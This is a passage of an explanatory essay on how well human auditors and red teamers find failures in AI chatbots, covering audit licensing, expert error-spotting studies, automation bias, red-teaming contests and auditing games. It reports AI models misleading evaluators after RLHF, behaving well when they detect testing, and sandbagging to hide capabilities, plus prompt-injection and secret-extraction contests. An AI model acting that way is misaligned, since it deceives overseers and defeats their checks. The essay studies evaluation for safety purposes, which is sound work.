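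| What it requires on skill | The audit team must together have the necessary abilities | The agency must consider whether staff have enough technical expertise | The auditor must follow accepted auditing standards and best practices |
| Test with known failures | None, but the agency could add one | None, but the agency could add one | None in the committee's account |

A compliance audit can also miss the failures a hospital most wants to know about, such as a model giving a wrong dose. An auditor under the Illinois law might correctly find that a developer wrote the required safety plan, followed it and put a senior person in charge. The auditor could do that job properly without ever checking whether the model gives wrong doses.

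The European Union's rules for general-purpose models give evaluators more support on paper. NPR reports that the AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it. Fortune (2026) reported in January that under the Act's voluntary Code of Practice, developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" are expected to give external evaluators free access for testing. MINT, citing AVERI, adds that signatories must ensure that qualified independent evaluators have adequate access, information and time. Those conditions would have helped SecureBio. Their value also depends on what makes an evaluator "qualified", because a developer could provide all of this to a team that wouldn't recognise the failures it saw.

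In a June 2026 discussion draft, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a federal centre that would license verification organisations, set their qualifications and discipline them. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed organisation twice a year. That same month, Anthropic proposed exploring a licensing system for evaluators.

For now, independent evaluation depends largely on promises. In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents under test attacked real websites, executives of six large technology companies signed a document at the White House. Among other steps, they made a voluntary promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Nearly 30 countries also support a joint statement that calls for independent evaluations.

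People disagree about whether legal duties make evaluations better. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong requirements can stop companies from testing for show. O'Shaughnessy warns that organisations that conduct an assessment only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, and that assessors may find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Both could be right about different companies. A duty to commission an audit should matter more to a developer that would otherwise have allowed none than to one that already gives its evaluators plenty of time.

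### Independent teams can still miss failures

People who favour certifying individuals can accept almost all of the argument for licensing organisations. They can agree that an evaluator without access to a system can't find many of its failures, and that one who fears losing the next contract may not report the failures they find. But they can reply that a team with full access and no conflicts of interest may still miss failures that are visible in the evidence it has.

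Suppose a chatbot has 100 failures. A skilled but rushed team runs tests that trigger 40 of them and recognises 90% of those, or 36. To stay on good terms with the developer, it leaves a quarter out of its report and publishes the other 27. A second team has full access, plenty of time and no reason to withhold findings. Its tests trigger 90 failures, but it recognises only 30% of them, so it also publishes 27.

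The law could help the first team a great deal, because with the second team's access and independence it would publish 81 failures. The second team already has everything the law can give it, so only better evaluators would raise its total. The value of each remedy also depends on the other. Access that exposes 90 failures instead of 40 would help the first team recognise 45 more, while a team that recognises only 30% of failures would gain 15.

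This objection to licensing is stronger the more evaluators differ in skill. If nearly all trained evaluators recognise between 85% and 90% of the failures they see, access and independence matter more, and licensing their organisation may be enough. If some recognise 90% and others 30%, a licence based on access and independence would give both groups the same status.

Licensing bodies usually rely on degrees, certificates and years of experience to tell good evaluators from poor ones. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argued, when opposing AB 1405, that auditors should be professionals with "appropriate certification confirming their credentials". These groups have an interest in limiting who can audit their members, but they could still be right that standards are needed. But a credential shows only that its holder once met someone's requirements. It is good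 evidence that the holder can find failures if the requirements included finding some, and otherwise it is only a proxy. Ten years of experience may not help much if nobody told the evaluator which failures they had missed.

A recent accreditation in cybersecurity shows how easily a buyer could mistake one kind of competence for another. CREST, an industry body, accredits firms that do penetration testing, attacking a client's system with permission to find its weaknesses. In July, CREST introduced an optional module for AI-enabled penetration testing (Poireault, 2026, *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*). Ten firms had earned it by early September (Poireault, 2026, *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*).

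CREST's accreditation recognises firms that use AI responsibly in their own testing work, but a hospital might take it as a sign that a firm can find failures in chatbots. CREST can also handle complaints against an accredited firm and discipline it, an advantage that a certificate for an individual might lack. This would protect the hospital only if somebody noticed that the firm had missed something.

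Some problems would remain under either reform. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, said it is very difficult to learn much from test results about behaviour in other settings. A model may also behave well because it recognises that someone is testing it. A licensed organisation staffed by certified evaluators could then miss every failure and wrongly report that the model has none.

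Since evaluators work in teams, a licensing body could examine teams. Before designating a verification organisation, California's agency could give the applicant's usual team a model with planted failures, along with the access and time it would have on a real job. The result would reflect how well the members work together, which testing each person separately might not. The result would become outdated as members left, so the agency would have to decide how many could leave before the licence lapsed.

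The agency could learn more by following what happens after an audit. SB 813 requires designated organisations to report each year on their methods, funding and governance, but not on the failures they missed. If an auditor reports no problem and users later find a serious one that existed at the time of the audit, the records preserved under AB 1405 should help an investigator find out why. The team may never have had access to the relevant part of the system, or it may have recorded the bad answer and judged it to be sound.

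## How well people recognise failures in AI output

An audit team can record a chatbot's bad answer and still mistake it for a good one. Researchers have measured how often people make this mistake by checking their judgments against an answer key. These tests only require people to spot failures, not to probe the system for them, but results still range from nearly perfect to worse than guessing.

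### Experts against an answer key

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five collections of long answers, some sound and some flawed, that experts have checked. The collections cover medicine, law, science and mathematics, programming, and Lojban, an invented language. The team built them mainly to test AI models, but also scored a few human experts for comparison. A longer version of the paper (2025) gives the experts' results in full.

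The team collected flaws differently depending on the subject. For medicine, it chose multiple-choice exam questions so that 80% of GPT-4's answers would be wrong. For programming, it had GPT-4 write solutions to competition problems and put a subtle bug in each solution. The team then ran the solutions to confirm that they failed, and kept the bugs that GPT-4 overlooked when checking them. For law, surgery and Lojban, GPT models argued for both sides of each question, and experts marked every sentence that seemed illogical, untrue or misleading. For science, experts edited false explanations until they might fool a non-expert with internet access.

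The team has no human scores for the science and mathematics collections. The others gave these results:

| Who checked what | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flaws correctly described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor, answers to exam questions | 44% | 8% | 34% |
| A lawyer, sentences about US law | 82% | 4% | 59% |
| A Lojban expert, sentences about grammar | 87% | 1% | 87% |
| Three doctors voting, sentences about surgery | 90% | 9% | 85% |
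| Programmers, short programs | 98% | 1% | Not measured |

The doctor missed more than half of the wrong answers, even though doctors in the project could search the web and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. The questions were hard for people too. On the full set of 319, each doctor agreed with the official answer only 51% to 59% of the time. The team dropped 97 questions because neither of the two doctors who reviewed them had chosen the official answer. Some of those official answers may be wrong, or may reflect American practice, while most of the doctors were British. If the rest are right, dropping those questions probably improved the doctor's results.

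The programmers had an advantage over the doctor because they could prove a program wrong, while there is no equally quick way to test a diagnosis. To reject a program, the programmers had to supply an input on which it failed, and to approve one, they had to supply four on which it worked.

People can also reject an answer for the wrong reason. The lawyer caught 82% of the flawed sentences but described the flaw recorded in the key for only 59%. A language model decided whether the descriptions matched, so some of the gap may come from differences in wording. In another exercise, programmers read arguments about whether a program worked. When an argument reached the right conclusion through faulty reasoning, they correctly described the flaw only 26% of the time. A hospital that wants a developer to fix its chatbot would need evaluators who can say what is wrong with an answer.

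These rates also apply only to fairly clear flaws. About a fifth of the sentences on law and surgery drew an objection from only one reviewer, and the team left them out of the test, although evaluators have to judge such doubtful cases in their work.

By 2025, the best models were much better than the doctor at identifying flaws in the medical answers. One correctly described 80% of them, compared with the doctor's 34%. In Lojban, only one of the eight models, OpenAI's o3, did about as well as the human expert.

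### Inserted bugs and persuasive answers

Programmers do worse on code that people ask chatbots to write in ordinary use. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which contractors inserted subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT and recorded them. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code. They could run it and look things up, and they spent about 50 minutes on each piece, but they caught far fewer of the bugs than ChatGPT did. CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to criticise code, caught even more.

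McAleese's team gives three reasons why the contractors found fewer bugs than the models. The most important is that the contractors made fewer comments. They also sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved, and some of the bugs were very hard to find. The team adds that some people could surely outperform the models, and that these contractors were a representative sample of those OpenAI employed. The inserted bugs would have been a good way to identify exceptional contractors.

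The models also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms.

The experiment also shows why an examiner might plant failures instead of collecting natural ones. OpenAI had natural bugs from its own records, but only ones that a person had already noticed. People find such bugs easier to spot, so a test made up of them would overstate an evaluator's ability. CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called flawless.

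Raters' mistakes can also change the models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Developers then adjust the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If people tend to approve a certain kind of wrong answer, training can reward the model for giving that kind of answer more often.

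Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people even when nobody intends it. They hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to check a model's answers to questions about long passages. Each answer came with an argument in its favour, and the evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. Ten students who knew Python checked programs, with ten minutes for each. All the evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and none knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

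On the reading questions, the evaluators caught 59% of the wrong answers before the model's training and 35% after it. When the team trained the model on the general public's preferences between chatbot answers, the share they caught fell from 53% to 30%. For programs, it fell by 18 percentage points. The training hardly made the models more accurate, but people approved their answers more often. In the worst case, the evaluators' verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

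After training, the model defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. The evaluators typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, and the researchers had rewarded the model for passing their two simplest tests. The model learned to write programs that passed the tests people would try but failed harder ones.

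The passages ran to several thousand words, too long to read carefully in three minutes, and the models were small even for their time. A hospital can therefore learn little from the exact figures about how well a pharmacist with an afternoon to spare would find failures in a current chatbot's output. But Wen's team had given its evaluators practice examples and checked their error rates, and the evaluators still did much worse once the model had changed. So certificates may need to expire even if newer models make no more mistakes than older ones.

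### Automation bias

Doctors who use a chatbot at work are usually trying to diagnose a patient rather than find failures. This makes them more vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the concept of automation bias to aviation research.

Researchers can measure how well people recognise failures in AI output by planting errors in it, as a trial in Pakistan did in the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the doctors, chosen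 at random, got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

Three physicians scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given sound recommendations averaged 85%, and those given some flawed ones averaged 73%. The first group's preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76% for the second group, and the gap was 18 points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the cases had planted errors, so the gap on those cases was probably larger. It would be about 37 points if the two groups did equally well on the other three cases.

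Some of that gap may not be automation bias. No group worked without ChatGPT, and correct advice on the three altered cases may have helped the first group do better than it would have alone. The comparison therefore measures the harm of bad advice relative to good advice, not relative to no advice. It also doesn't provide a hit rate or a false-alarm rate, because nobody asked the doctors to report errors. A doctor could have avoided the bad advice by ignoring ChatGPT entirely, without noticing any errors.

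*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) isolates the harm more clearly by comparing experts' judgements before and after they saw the AI's. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, where the important threshold was 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of that threshold. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one 38 times, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good.

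Those 38 cases of automation bias are 7% of all 560 assessments. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, when it could not have misled anyone, so the share of wrong advice that changed a correct judgement must have been higher than 7%.

People who change their minds because of AI often can't tell whether they were right to. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and got worse for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than the remaining students did, so they seem to have noticed its influence without knowing whether it had helped.

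Evaluators' confidence isn't a good guide to their accuracy either. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when an AI tool suggested it and 40% of the time when the tool was wrong. They tended to be more confident when the tool was on, but their confidence didn't depend on whether its suggestion was correct. A hospital therefore shouldn't rely on evaluators to judge how well they resist bad advice.

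### Recognising a machine from its conversation

Turing tests provide more evidence about how people judge text, and their answer keys are hard to dispute. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi and colleagues) compared three kinds of judge on the same conversations. First, 111 undergraduates played 616 live games. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with one hidden partner for up to five minutes, then said whether the partner was a person or a machine. Most of the machines were versions of GPT-4o with different instructions, and some were ELIZA. Another 50 participants from the same population then read and judged 50 transcripts each. Finally, GPT-4o judged the transcripts.

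| Judge | Overall accuracy | Machines recognised | Humans mistaken for machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live interrogators | 64% | 60% | 29% |
| Transcript readers | 60% | 53% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 25% | 8% |

The partner was a machine in 64% of the games, so answering "machine" every time would have matched the live interrogators' overall accuracy. The interrogators did have some ability to tell machines from humans, since they said "machine" about twice as often when the partner was a machine as when it was a human. GPT-4o was less able to do so and judged 81% of the partners to be human. Newer models have done much better at similar tasks.

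The small difference between live interrogators and readers could easily be due to chance. In an earlier version of the experiment, the interrogators led by 16 points, but the two groups came from different populations. Being able to ask questions seems to have helped less than one would expect, possibly because the interrogators didn't know which questions to ask.

The machine's writing style mattered far more. When GPT-4o was told little more than to pass for human, readers took it for a person 30% of the time. When it was told to write informally and make spelling mistakes, this rose to 84%, higher than the rate for real people. Readers judged ELIZA correctly 88% of the time, so they weren't simply careless.

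Readers who said they knew a lot about language models, had used them often, or thought they had done well were no more accurate than the rest. However, 50 readers may have been too few to detect a modest benefit from knowledge or experience. Accuracy also didn't improve over the 50 transcripts, but readers weren't told which verdicts were right until the experiment was over, and practice with feedback might have helped.

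Like other Turing tests, this experiment measured how well people detect a machine, not how well they find failures. The readers mostly judged tone, personality and grammar, and had no reference to consult, whereas a pharmacist can look up a dose. The experiment still adds to the evidence against choosing evaluators because they use chatbots a lot, and it suggests that having read many transcripts is no better a reason.

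### What raises and lowers hit rates

Expertise helps, but its benefit may show only when the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with simulated suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, AI right | Correct ratings, AI wrong |
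|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists did almost equally well, so a hospital that had watched them work with a reliable AI would have seen no reason to prefer the experienced ones. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but even they were wrong more than half the time.

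The expertise also has to fit the output. OpenAI's contractors knew Python, but missed bugs that involved libraries they hadn't used.

Giving evaluators more time helps up to a point. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but when they did abandon them, it made their estimates less accurate. Three minutes was clearly too short for the passages in Wen's experiment. However, OpenAI's contractors missed many bugs in 50 minutes, and the doctor in FindTheFlaws missed most of the wrong answers despite having no strict time limit. More time won't help much if evaluators don't know what to look for or stop looking once they have found one problem.

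People find fewer failures in polished output because polish removes the clues they use. Training on human approval had this effect on the answers and programs that Wen and colleagues studied. A polished answer may also be wrong only because of what it leaves out, as when a chatbot gives the right dose but doesn't mention a dangerous interaction. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in automatically transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But it warns that omissions may be especially hard to find, since the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

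How well people find failures when they are rare is less clear. Failures in most of these experiments were far more common than a hospital would tolerate, and people who expect failures may look harder for them. FindTheFlaws provides a partial test. About halfway through, the team told the doctors that the model had got only 20% of the questions right. One doctor's rate of agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%. The rate for the others, who took turns as the second reviewer, stayed at 54%. The doctors therefore still accepted more than half of the model's answers after they had been told that it was usually wrong.

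People didn't accept everything from a much more reliable model either. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the model was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those 120, pathologists adopted the model's error in a way that met the trial's strict definition of harm. That is 10% of the model's errors but only 0.2% of all observations, mainly because the model was seldom wrong. To interpret the 10%, we would also need to know how many of the 120 the pathologists would have got right on their own. None of these experiments changed only the frequency of failures, so they can't show whether people miss more failures because failures are rare.

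False alarms are more of a problem when failures are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives one bad answer in every 1,000, and an evaluator matches the lawyer in FindTheFlaws, catching 82% of bad answers and wrongly reporting 4% of good ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the evaluator would report about 41, and at most one would be a real failure. Someone would have to check those 41 to find it.

One remedy is to show people which AI recommendations may be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 doctors trained in using AI. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and the researchers had again planted errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a score and traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average from three other language models. These doctors' reasoning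 scored 7.6 points higher than the others', though the true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

The trial tested the two kinds of information together, so it can't show which one helped. If it was the traffic lights, machines did much of the spotting, and the doctors' results would depend on how often the lights were right. An error that all three models missed would get a green light, and a doctor who trusted the lights might check that recommendation less carefully than they would without one.

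## How well people find failures by probing deployed systems

The people in those experiments were shown the faulty answers, but an evaluator who probes a chatbot has to think of questions it might get wrong.

Large red-teaming exercises show that people can find many failures in AI systems, but very few show whether people find most of them. A hospital needs to know this before it relies on a report that lists no failures in a chatbot. An evaluator who confirms 50 failures in a chatbot that has 1,000 has missed 95% of them.

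### Crowdworkers and hackers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic in which 324 American crowdworkers held short conversations with the company's language models and tried to make them say something harmful. The crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts and rated about 35% of their own as successful.

Other people often disagreed with those ratings. Three reviewers re-rated each of 1,000 conversations. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement among the four raters was 0.32 for the five-point ratings and 0.49 for a yes or no. The team deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so the raters may have applied different standards. Evaluators should disagree less when they work to a stated requirement, such as the correct dose of a drug.

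About 50 of the crowdworkers made roughly 80% of the attempts. The number of attempts doesn't measure skill, and some of these workers raised theirs by reusing one sentence with a few words changed, since they were paid for each set of conversations. Ganguli and colleagues also estimated how effective each person was, using another model's scores for how harmful the replies were, and found that some people were particularly effective and others were not.

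In 38,961 attempts, the crowdworkers found thousands of failures but missed whole categories. The models had learned from computer code as well as ordinary text, yet the researchers saw no attempts to misuse their ability to write programs. Anthropic staff, testing informally, found successful types of attack that did not appear in the crowdworkers' data.

A much more public exercise took place at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested language models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, and submitted 2,702 results for judging. ITPro Today reports that the judges accepted 76% of submissions claiming to show faulty mathematics, 61% of those on geographic misinformation and 45% of those on legal misinformation.

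Those percentages are shares of submissions, not the share of people who succeeded, and contestants presumably submitted the attempts they thought had worked. Someone who tried for an hour, got nowhere and submitted nothing would not have lowered them. Contestants also averaged only 1.2 submissions each, so it is hard to tell from these figures how much they differed in skill.

A later DEF CON challenge came closer to an evaluator's job. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an account by one of the winners. The organisers wanted major flaws missing from the model card (a document describing what a model is supposed to do), not just one-off cases of a model breaking its rules.

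### Competitions with thousands of successes

The largest public competitions since then have tested AI agents, which can take actions such as sending an email or changing a file. Gray Swan, a company that runs online red-teaming contests, held two in 2025 with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Testers tried to make an agent in a simulated setting do something it shouldn't. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second, which dealt with attacks through material that an agent reads, such as emails and web pages.

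| | First competition | Second competition |
|---|---|---|
| When | March to April 2025 | Late 2025 |
| Testers | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Every model failed in both competitions. Automated judges scored most of the attempts and may have counted some failed attempts as successes, but there are far too many successes for such mistakes to change the overall result.

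However, the success rates don't show how good the testers were. They give the share of attempts that caused a failure, not the share of failures that the testers found. They also depend heavily on the model. In the second competition, 8.5% of attempts succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Testers could switch between models whose names they couldn't see, so one who spent three weeks on the weaker model might have had 17 times as many successes as an equally skilled rival on the stronger one. The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Testers could try an attack privately before submitting it, and counting only submitted attacks raises the success rate from 3.2% to 12.8%.

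Dziemian and colleagues believe a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. They base this partly on how unevenly the contributions were spread, but that could reflect effort as well as skill, as with Anthropic's crowdworkers.

The testers also kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate until the end. If they had been running out of failures to find, successes should have become rarer, so this suggests that plenty remained. But Dziemian and colleagues counted successful attacks, not separate weaknesses, and removed only exact duplicates, so a tester could score again by rewording a successful attack. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios, so a fairly small number of underlying weaknesses could account for many of the 8,648 successes.

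Testers in the second competition also had help that a hospital's evaluator would lack. They knew which harmful action they were supposed to cause, and they could read the conversation leading up to it. The competition therefore tested whether people could cause a failure they already had in mind, whereas an evaluator with a new medical chatbot first has to think of what might go wrong.

Gray Swan has repeated the second competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. The report describes a newer contest, which offers rewards for attacks on agents in commercial use, as the largest and most realistic of its kind. Reflection is one of the contest's sponsors, so its opinion is not independent. A larger contest also would not show how many failures remain undiscovered.

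### Government exercises

Governments have run smaller exercises, and in one of them the organisers chose testers by their results. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the public red-teaming part of NIST's pilot in autumn 2024. Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did. They tried to make chatbots for television, meals and travel break their rules. The organisers then drew on the 30 highest scorers to test products from four companies at a conference in October.

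This was a simple way to find promising evaluators, and it could have shown whether people who do well against one system also do well against another. Kennedy and colleagues give no success rates for either event, so it is unclear whether the top scorers were skilled or partly lucky.

NIST also asked its red teamers how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, and whether it was obvious when one had. The last question matters because testers who can't recognise failures will report too few of them. A questionnaire can't fully solve that problem, since testers don't know about the failures they overlooked.

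The clearest evidence about the share of failures people find comes from Singapore. In January 2026 the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together more than 80 testers from 14 Asian countries, with backgrounds that included AI research, cybersecurity and linguistics. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes seven simulated applications, each with a secret it was supposed to protect. After some practical training, the testers had three hours to extract the secrets from an English version of each application and from a version in a language of their own country, 14 tasks in all.

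Every tester extracted at least one secret in each language, but only six, fewer than one in ten, extracted all 14. The organisers could have truthfully reported a 100% success rate by counting partial success. They knew what testers had missed only because they had planted the secrets themselves.

The result doesn't show that the other testers lacked the skill, because some may have run out of time. Three hours allows about 13 minutes for each task, and the scoring rewarded speed. IMDA doesn't say how many secrets a typical tester found. The testers knew that every application had a secret, which would have encouraged them to keep trying when a real evaluator might have stopped.

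In at least one case, the difficulty of finding a failure depended heavily on the language used. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes an application that took more than an hour and 58 techniques to defeat in English. When questioned in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, it revealed its secret in response to the first question. An excellent evaluator who spoke only English might have tested the application for an hour and reported no failures.

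IMDA also found that the same input could produce a leak on one occasion and a refusal on another. An evaluator can therefore ask the right question and still miss the failure. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a question 10% of the time, asking 20 times instead of once raises the chance of seeing that answer from 10% to 88%.

### Auditing games

The Singapore testers knew what they were looking for, whereas in a blind auditing game, one group plants a flaw in a model and another has to find it without knowing how the first group trained the model. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game at Anthropic in 2025, in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Their game didn't include harmless models designed to attract false alarms.

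Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included such models in their own game, which the UK AI Security Institute ran with the research organisation FAR.AI. A model sandbags when it hides how capable it is, for example by doing badly on a test of dangerous knowledge. A "red team" of three or four people trained five models. Two sandbagged on some tests, and the other three were harmless but could have distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A "blue team" of the same size had to identify the sandbagging models.

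The blue team started with 160 person-hours. It could question the models, read their test answers and examine their internal activity, but could not retrain them. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three harmless models, for a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 100%.

The team then had another 80 person-hours with the same models and could retrain them. Retraining exposed the sandbagger it had missed, because a single worked example sharply improved that model's performance. But retraining also improved some of the harmless models, which made them look suspicious. In the end, the team classified two of the five models correctly. Declaring every model harmless would have got three right, but it would have missed every sandbagger.

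The blue team had better access and more time than most outside evaluators get, so its results suggest that those conditions may not be enough. But the test was unusually hard, because the red team had designed its models to defeat the blue team, as a dishonest developer might. Failures that arise by accident may be easier to find. In a practice game with simpler models and 40 person-hours, the blue team did better but still missed one of two sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate how often such audits would succeed.

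After the game, the two teams worked together and found other methods that looked promising. Taylor and colleagues don't treat these as strong evidence that the blue team could have won. Choosing a good method is much easier when you already know which models have the flaw, and an evaluator with a deadline can try only a few methods.

### The missing denominator

In a game like this, the red team can count the failures the blue team missed, but nobody can do that for a deployed system. An evaluator who reports 30 failures may have found 30 out of 40 or 30 out of 600, and readers of the report can't tell which.

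A long list of failures could mean that the evaluator is good or that the chatbot is bad. If a hospital used these lists to compare evaluators, it would tend to favour those who had tested the worst products. Giving every evaluator the same chatbot would make the comparison fair, but it would show only who found more failures, not whether anyone had found most of them.

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and concluded that instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal. Some exercises told testers to look for any harmful behaviour, while others named a single area such as medicine. Time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks. A hospital that asks an evaluator to look for wrong doses will probably hear little about breaches of confidentiality, but that wouldn't show that breaches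 are rare.

They also tested 45 versions of the instructions in an experiment with 22,500 attacks. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples of harm, and less often when they defined it. The attacker was a language model, so people might respond differently. But the experiment gives a hospital another reason to ask about an evaluator's instructions before judging the results.

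Evaluators can't show that they have found every failure in a deployed system, because nobody knows how many it has. OWASP, a software-security organisation, warns companies that hire red teamers about vague claims of complete coverage, according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*.

### Estimating what two evaluators missed

The total number of failures can sometimes be estimated from the overlap between two evaluators' findings. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes the equivalent for software security. One team looks for weaknesses but leaves them unfixed, and a second team then searches independently.

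Suppose two evaluators test the same chatbot. The first finds 20 failures and the second finds 15, of which 5 are on both lists. The second evaluator has found 5 of the first evaluator's 20, or 25%. If that is also the share of all failures that the second evaluator finds, then 15 is 25% of the total, and the total is 60. In general, if the evaluators find *a* and *b* failures and have *c* in common, the estimated total is

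*ab* / *c* = (20 × 15) / 5 = 60.

Together the two evaluators have found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different failures, so about 30 of the estimated 60 remain. The first evaluator's estimated hit rate is 20 out of 60 (33%), and the second's is 15 out of 60 (25%). These estimates don't require an answer key, but they depend on several assumptions that often don't hold for AI systems.

The evaluators must work independently. If they took the same course and learned to try the same questions, they will tend to find the same failures, and the estimate will be too low. If they divide the work, so that one asks about children and the other about pregnancy, they will find few of the same failures, and the estimate will be too high.

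All the failures must also be about equally easy to find for at least one of the evaluators. This assumption is the least likely to hold, and when it doesn't, the method can badly underestimate the number of hard-to-find failures. Suppose a chatbot has 20 obvious failures, each of which either evaluator has a 70% chance of finding, and 80 obscure ones, each with a 5% chance. On average, each evaluator will find 18 failures, and they will have 10 in common. The estimate will be 18 × 18 / 10, or about 32, when the true total is 100. They will have found 26 between them, so the hospital will believe that about 6 remain when there are 74.

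The lists must contain only real failures. If each list in the original example had included five false alarms that were not on the other, removing them would leave 15 and 10 failures with 5 in common, and the estimated total would fall from 60 to 30. Whoever compares the lists must also judge correctly whether two reports describe the same failure. If they missed two of the five matches, the estimate would rise to 100.

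Chance also matters when the overlap is small. Even if there were 60 failures and every assumption held, two such evaluators could easily find 3 or 7 of the same failures instead of 5, which would give an estimate of 100 or 43. The hospital should treat the estimate as a rough indication that many failures remain, not as a count.

Finally, the system must stay the same. *Vulnerability Forecasting* points out that the estimate may be of little use if developers are changing the software quickly. A chatbot's developer may update it between the two evaluations, which may remove some failures and introduce others. The first evaluator would also have to keep quiet about any failures until the second had finished, which would be irresponsible if patients were already using the chatbot. A hospital could avoid both problems by hiring the two evaluators at the same time and having them test a copy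 that nobody else uses.

Another method estimates the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests so far. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing, in which a program automatically tries huge numbers of inputs. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen patient questions reveal 30 kinds of failure, 12 of them only once. The chance that the next question will reveal a new kind is then about 12 in 1,000, so the hospital could expect to ask about 83 more before seeing one.

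The formula is useful for random questions, but human evaluators follow up suspicious answers and try things that few patients would say. Good evaluators are worth hiring because they do this, but it means the formula doesn't apply to their results. The formula also doesn't distinguish a trivial new failure from a deadly one.

### How little evaluators' findings overlap

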